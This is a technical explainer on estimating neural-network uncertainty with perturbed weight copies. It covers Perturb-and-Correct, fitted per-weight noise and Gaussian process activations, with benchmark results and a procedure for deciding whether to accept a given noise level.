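Keeping the original predictions removes every side effect on the answer itself, including mean shift and loss of accuracy. In a language model, all the text the user reads comes from the unperturbed network. The user also gives up the benefits of averaging, such as the lower NLL that PEP achieved, but can still apply temperature scaling to the base network.

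The error estimate still reflects the faults of the copies. Copies damaged by the noise will disagree on inputs that the base network handles well, and the size of the disagreement still depends on how the weights are scaled. A shift in the copies' mean prediction causes another problem. Suppose the base network predicts 10 and three copies predict 11.8, 12.0 and 12.2. Their standard deviation is 0.2, so an error bar of two standard deviations around the base prediction runs from 9.6 to 10.4 and contains none of the copies' predictions. Using the copies' typical distance from the base prediction, 2.0, in place of the standard deviation would make the error bar too wide if the shift is only an artefact of noise in the ReLU units.

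Classifiers have a similar problem. The base network might choose class A while the ensemble average gives A a probability of 0.40 and B a probability of 0.45. Reporting "A, 40%" would hide that the copies give B a higher probability on average.

It therefore helps to build copies that agree with the base network wherever there are data to check them against.

### Fitting the noise to each weight

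Singh and Mishra (2021), in *Probabilistic Trust Intervals for Out of Distribution Detection*, made an early attempt at this. They keep the trained weights fixed and train a separate noise scale σ for each one, using the loss

average NLL of the copies + π₁s² − π₂ log σ

Here s² is the variance of the copies' class probabilities on the training data, summed over the classes, and π₁ and π₂ are constants the user sets. The first two terms shrink the noise on weights where it harms the predictions or makes the copies disagree. The last term keeps σ from shrinking to zero.

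Adding noise changed accuracy by at most 0.24 percentage points for four of the five image classifiers. For the fifth, which classified house numbers in photographs, accuracy fell from 95.93% to 94.43%. Each result comes from a single draw of the noise.

Singh and Mishra also set the noise by hand on their classifier of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 on every weight cut its accuracy from about 98% to 10%. Much weaker noise was poor at separating digits from pictures of clothing. At a true-positive rate of 95%, its false-positive rate was about 55%, compared with 12.5% for the fitted noise and 27.5% for the plain softmax score.

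### Perturb-and-Correct

Singh and Mishra preserve the original predictions by making the noise smaller, while *Perturb and Correct* keeps the noise large and corrects for its effects in the next layer.

1. Choose a hidden layer and draw a few random directions in the space of its weights, usually 20. All the copies share these directions.
2. For each copy, add a random combination of the directions to the layer's weights.
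3. Run some of the training inputs (the calibration data) through the original layer and the noisy one, and record the signals that leave each.
4. Refit the weights of the next layer so that it turns the noisy signals into the same values that it computed from the original signals.
5. To add noise to more than one layer, work from the input towards the output and correct each layer before perturbing the next. Then start again with new random numbers for the next copy.

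The refit in step 4 is a ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large changes. It chooses the weights W and offsets b that minimise

Σ ‖W h̃(x) + b − (W₀h(x) + b₀)‖² + λ(‖W − W₀‖² + ‖b − b₀‖²)

where h and h̃ are the original and noisy signals, and W₀ and b₀ belong to the base network. The calculation needs no labels, because its target is the base network's own internal signal. The offset b can absorb a constant shift in the signals, which is useful in networks with batch normalisation, since the method leaves their stored statistics unchanged.

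The network with two hidden units from an earlier section shows what the correction does:

f(x) = w₁ · ReLU(w₂x) + w₃ · ReLU(−w₄x)

All four weights are 1, and the calibration data contain only positive inputs. Suppose the noise changes w₂ to 1.25 and w₄ to 0.9. The regression lowers w₁ to about 0.8, which brings the output at x = 1 back to about 1. The other unit outputs zero on all the calibration data, so the penalty keeps w₃ at 1, and the output at x = −1 falls to 0.9. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on w₂ and w₄, the copies' outputs are almost identical at x = 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.1 at x = −1.

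### What the correction leaves behind

*Perturb and Correct* derives an exact formula for the error that remains. Let y(x) be the layer's signals with a 1 added to the list, so that the offset counts as one more weight, and let Θ be the original weights of the next layer. The noise changes y(x) by Δy(x). After the refit, the next layer's values still differ from the original ones by

r(x) = Θ · [Δy(x) − Σᵢ αᵢ(x) Δy(xᵢ)]

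The sum runs over the calibration examples xᵢ. The coefficients αᵢ(x) come from the regression and depend on how well a combination of the calibration signals can reproduce the signals at x.

The correction uses the changes seen on the calibration data to predict the change at x, then removes the predicted part. This leaves little change on a familiar input, but the prediction can fail on an unfamiliar one, leaving each copy with a different error because its noise is different. At x = −1 in the example, the change happens in a unit that never changed on the calibration data, so the correction removes none of it.

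The formula holds for noise of any size. *Perturb and Correct* checked it on three simulated robots and found agreement to within rounding error. A first-order approximation, like the one behind linearised Laplace, was accurate only for noise 30 to 300 times smaller than the noise in the experiments.

If an unfamiliar input activates the same units in similar combinations, the correction works there too, and the copies agree whether or not the base network is right. The correction also doesn't solve the problem of scale. Changing w₃ and w₄ from 1 and 1 to 0.1 and 10 leaves the function the same but reduces the spread at x = −1 from 0.1 to 0.01.

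The correction has limits even on familiar inputs. A CIFAR-10 classifier was 95.6% accurate at the chosen noise scale, about 35% accurate at twice that scale, and 10% accurate (chance level) at four times that scale. The regression also needs enough data. In the robot networks, it had to fit 201 numbers for each unit of the corrected layer. With about 201 calibration examples, the fit matched those examples but did worst on new inputs. A small ridge penalty reduced the error on new inputs by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

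### Tests on images

The largest test used a vision transformer with 86.6 million parameters, trained on ImageNet. Noise was added to the weights in the first half of the last feed-forward block, and the regression refitted the second half using 32,768 training images. The noise was twice as large as the original weights of that first half, measured by the square root of the sum of squares. The network probably kept working because a residual connection carries most of the signal past the block.

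The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images, in per cent. The near sets resemble ImageNet more closely than the far sets do.

| Score | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Noise without correction | 72.5 | 84.4 |
| Plain softmax | 73.5 | 86.0 |
| Last-layer Laplace (KFAC) | 73.0 | 87.4 |
| Perturb-and-Correct | 76.5 | 87.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 78.8 | 92.6 |

Without the correction, adding noise gave worse results than adding none. The correction added about 4 points on the near sets and 3.5 on the far sets. At twice this noise level, the corrected copies together lost 1.0 point of accuracy, while the uncorrected copies lost 10.8.

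Mahalanobis distance did best, and it needs no noise. It measures how far an image's signals in the last layer lie from the average for a class, giving more weight to directions in which familiar images hardly vary. Those directions contained most of the useful information. Using only the 96 directions with the least variation gave a near AUROC of 81.8, compared with 68.3 for the 96 with the most. The perturbed copies moved the signals mainly in the other directions, with only 4.7% of their effect in the 96 most informative ones, so the copies could agree on an image that the distance score flagged.

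On CIFAR-10, Perturb-and-Correct had the highest AUROC. These figures are averages over three separately trained networks, and the deep ensemble contains five:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Near AUROC (%) | Far AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 95.7 | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 95.8 | 89.0 | 93.0 |
| SWAG | 95.4 | 90.0 | 94.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.6 | 91.1 | 94.6 |
| Perturb-and-Correct | 95.6 | 91.6 | 95.1 |

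The lead over the deep ensemble is about half a point, but the ensemble is one point more accurate. The comparison does not include dropout or the plain softmax score.

### Tests on simulated robots

The comparison with dropout comes from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Small networks learned to predict how 11 simulated systems, from a pendulum to a humanoid, would move when a skilled controller operated them. The far data came from random actions instead. The table ranks six methods in each environment and averages the ranks, so 1 is best:

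| Method | Error on familiar data | NLL on far data | AUROC on far data | Rank correlation on far data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb-and-Correct | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Laplace | 3.2 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Dropout | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| SWAG | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Subspace inference | 3.0 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Subspace inference samples weights from a few directions found during training. The last column concerns how well the predicted variance ranks the actual errors.

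Some of the results on familiar data are puzzling. For the four-legged Ant, Perturb-and-Correct had an error of 0.29, while the other methods had errors from 0.55 to 0.67. A correction that reproduces the base network's predictions should not halve the error, so the methods may not have started from equally good networks.

The Humanoid results show how much the settings matter. In a separate study with 27 random seeds, the far AUROC was at least 0.98 for three other robots but 0.343 for the Humanoid, so the Humanoid's random actions usually looked more familiar than its skilled ones. In the main comparison, which used ten seeds and different settings, the Humanoid's far AUROC was 0.837, and every other method's was below 0.29. The score was the total variance, which includes the data variance that the network predicts, so a low score does not have to mean that the copies agreed.

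### Costs

Building 50 corrected copies of a robot network took less than two seconds after training. For the CIFAR-10 classifier it took at most about 100 seconds, compared with 8,010 seconds to train the base network. Training 50 classifiers separately would take about 400,500 seconds, or more than four and a half days, and would require 50 times the storage.

That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the deep ensembles in the quality tests had only five networks. Training five networks takes about 40,000 seconds, roughly five times as long as training one network and correcting its copies. Each prediction then takes five runs with the ensemble, compared with 50 runs with 50 copies. With equal numbers of networks and copies, the two methods make predictions at almost the same speed.

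Adding noise only near the end of the network avoids much of the extra computation. The 20 copies of the ImageNet model share all the computation before the last block, so together they processed 98.4 images per second, compared with 100.4 for the base network alone.

### Gaussian process activations

*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) presents Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA), a method that attaches uncertainty to the network's activations. It leaves the weights unchanged and uses no perturbed copies.

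A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It begins with a guess at the function and a level of uncertainty. Each observed value corrects the guess and reduces the uncertainty nearby. GAPA applies this to a unit's non-linear function φ, such as the ReLU, as though φ were partly unknown. It uses φ itself as the guess, and the observations are the values of φ at inputs stored from the training data. The updated guess at a new input z is

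φ(z) + A(z) · [observed values − φ(stored inputs)]

where A(z) contains the weights given to the observations. The bracket is always zero, because the observed values are φ(stored inputs). The guess therefore stays equal to φ everywhere, and only the uncertainty changes. With one stored input at distance d, the variance is

c²(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²))

This is zero at the stored input, 0.63c² at distance ℓ, and almost c² at distance 3ℓ. Bergna and colleagues set c and ℓ from simple statistics of the training signals, such as the median distance between them. To save computation, they group the stored inputs into clusters and use only the 50 cluster centres nearest to each new input.

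The variance then passes through the rest of the network in a single run. A linear layer multiplies it by the squared weights, and a non-linear function multiplies it by its squared slope. This method assumes that the units' errors are independent. If two signals each have variance 0.04 and the next layer combines them with weights of 3 and −1, the method gives a variance of 0.40. If the two errors always move together, the true variance is 0.16.

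GAPA in effect turns distance from the training data into an error bar. The size of the error bar is less well justified than its tendency to grow away from familiar data, because a ReLU's output is known exactly for any input, and c and ℓ do not depend on how often the network is wrong.

GAPA keeps the base network's outputs the same by carrying the original values forward and tracking the variance alongside them. If the activations varied at random, later layers would shift the average, but GAPA leaves out this shift, as linearised Laplace does.

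GAPA does change a classifier's probabilities, because it divides each logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the logit's variance, before applying the softmax. Unequal variances could also change the top class. For example, a logit of 2.0 with a variance of 10 shrinks to 0.90, which is below a competing logit of 1.5 with no variance. In the experiments, however, accuracy matched the base network's to the precision reported.

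Bergna and colleagues tested GAPA on a 56-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, using photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs. GAPA raised the AUROC for detecting these photographs from 0.924 to 0.953 and lowered the NLL on CIFAR-10 from 0.252 to 0.230. A more elaborate version of Laplace reached an AUROC of 0.960 and an NLL of 0.188, but it took 364 seconds to run on the test set, while GAPA took 3.3 seconds.

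The calibration results are mixed. On handwritten digits, the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing rose from 0.919 to 0.963, but the ECE rose from 0.5% to 1.6%. A second table in the paper gives an ECE of 4.9% for what appears to be the same test. On a regression task with taxi journeys, GAPA had the lowest NLL of any method but did worse than the base network on another score for probability forecasts.

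Bergna and colleagues also attached GAPA to a Llama language model with three billion parameters, after storing signals from Wikipedia text. GAPA's score separated Wikipedia text from other web text better than any single temperature could, even one chosen on the test data. But they point out that the web text was probably familiar to Llama. The test therefore shows that GAPA can detect text unlike the stored sample, not that it can detect gaps in the model's knowledge. The stored signals also take up a lot of memory, which they consider the method's main limitation.

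### An acceptance procedure

None of these methods makes testing unnecessary. A user can decide whether to accept a particular kind and amount of noise as follows.

1. Divide the data. Use one part to fit the noise or the correction, another to choose σ, and a third for a final test that nobody looks at earlier.
2. Before seeing any results, set the largest loss of accuracy that is acceptable, and a similar limit for the NLL.
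3. Compare the noisy predictions with the base network's on the same inputs, for each class and each task separately. Count the answers that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right.
4. Test behaviour that the main score leaves out, such as refusals and answer formats in language models, where noise can change both. Do this for each copy as well as for the ensemble.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the spread and the actual error.
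6. Repeat the tests on shifted data, meaning data that differ from the training data in ways the user expects to meet.
7. Compare the results with scores that need no noise, such as softmax confidence, temperature scaling and Mahalanobis distance.

If the base network gives all the answers, steps 2 to 4 are no longer needed to protect those answers from the noise. The steps still show whether the noisy copies resemble the base network, whose errors the copies are supposed to estimate.

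The limit on NLL in step 2 matters because noise can make a model's confidence much less reliable while barely changing its accuracy. *Perturb and Correct* includes a test on a text classifier that sorts messages from bank customers into 77 types. Uncorrected noise lowered its accuracy only to 92.1%, compared with 92.5% for the corrected copies, but its ECE was 52.5% instead of 3.1%. With uncorrected noise, its average confidence must therefore have been only about 40%.

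Step 4 needs large samples to detect rare failures. If a copy correctly refuses all 300 requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

For step 5, the user ranks the inputs by spread and again by error, then computes the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means that inputs with smaller spreads tend to have larger errors. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the user can instead compute an AUROC for detecting wrong answers. The user needs to check the correlation separately on familiar and shifted data. For the Ant robot, Perturb-and-Correct had a correlation of 0.72 on familiar data and 0.31 under random actions. For the inverted pendulum, SWAG's correlation fell from 0.61 on familiar data to −0.57 under random actions.

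### Applying it to the ImageNet classifier

*Perturb and Correct* followed much of this procedure on ImageNet. It used 32,768 training images for the correction, another 8,192 to choose the noise and the ridge penalty, and 8,192 more to fit a temperature. The final test used the 50,000 official validation images.

A noise level passed only if the 95% upper confidence bound on its accuracy loss was at most 0.50 percentage points. The bound came from resampling the 8,192 images many times and comparing the base network with its noisy copies on the same images. If 2% of the images change between right and wrong, the margin of error is about 0.26 points, so the measured loss can be at most about 0.24 points.

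The largest noise level to pass was twice the size of the original weights. On the final test, accuracy fell by 0.24 points, from 81.07% to 80.83%. This is a loss of 119 images out of 50,000, well within the limit. The NLL improved from 0.848 to 0.805 and the ECE from 9.1% to 5.4%. Some or all of that improvement may come from the temperature, because the comparison does not include the base network with its own fitted temperature.

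The uncorrected noise would also have met the accuracy limit on the final test, with 80.62%. But its NLL was 0.905, worse than the base network's, and it was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the plain softmax score. It would have failed both step 2 and step 7.

The paper does not report accuracy by class. The test set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, so a loss of 119 correct predictions could in principle include every image in two classes. A comparison by class would reveal this, but it has to allow for chance. If 1% of images went from right to wrong and the changes were spread randomly across classes, fewer than one of the 1,000 classes would be expected to have five or more new errors, so any class with that many deserves a closer look.

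The classifier was tested on the near and far sets of shifted data described above. These sets were not used directly to choose the noise, but the test was not completely blind, because an earlier trial had used such data before the paper's selection rule was chosen. Raising the allowed loss from 0.50 to 1.00 point increased the near AUROC only from 76.5% to 77.3%, and reducing it to 0.25 points lowered the AUROC to 75.6%.

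Mahalanobis distance is better than the corrected copies for flagging unfamiliar images. Its AUROC was 2.3 points higher on the near sets and 4.7 points higher on the far sets, and it keeps the accuracy at exactly 81.07%. Someone who wants probabilities averaged over several plausible networks has a reason to use the corrected copies, but should first check that the copies have a lower NLL than the base network with temperature scaling.
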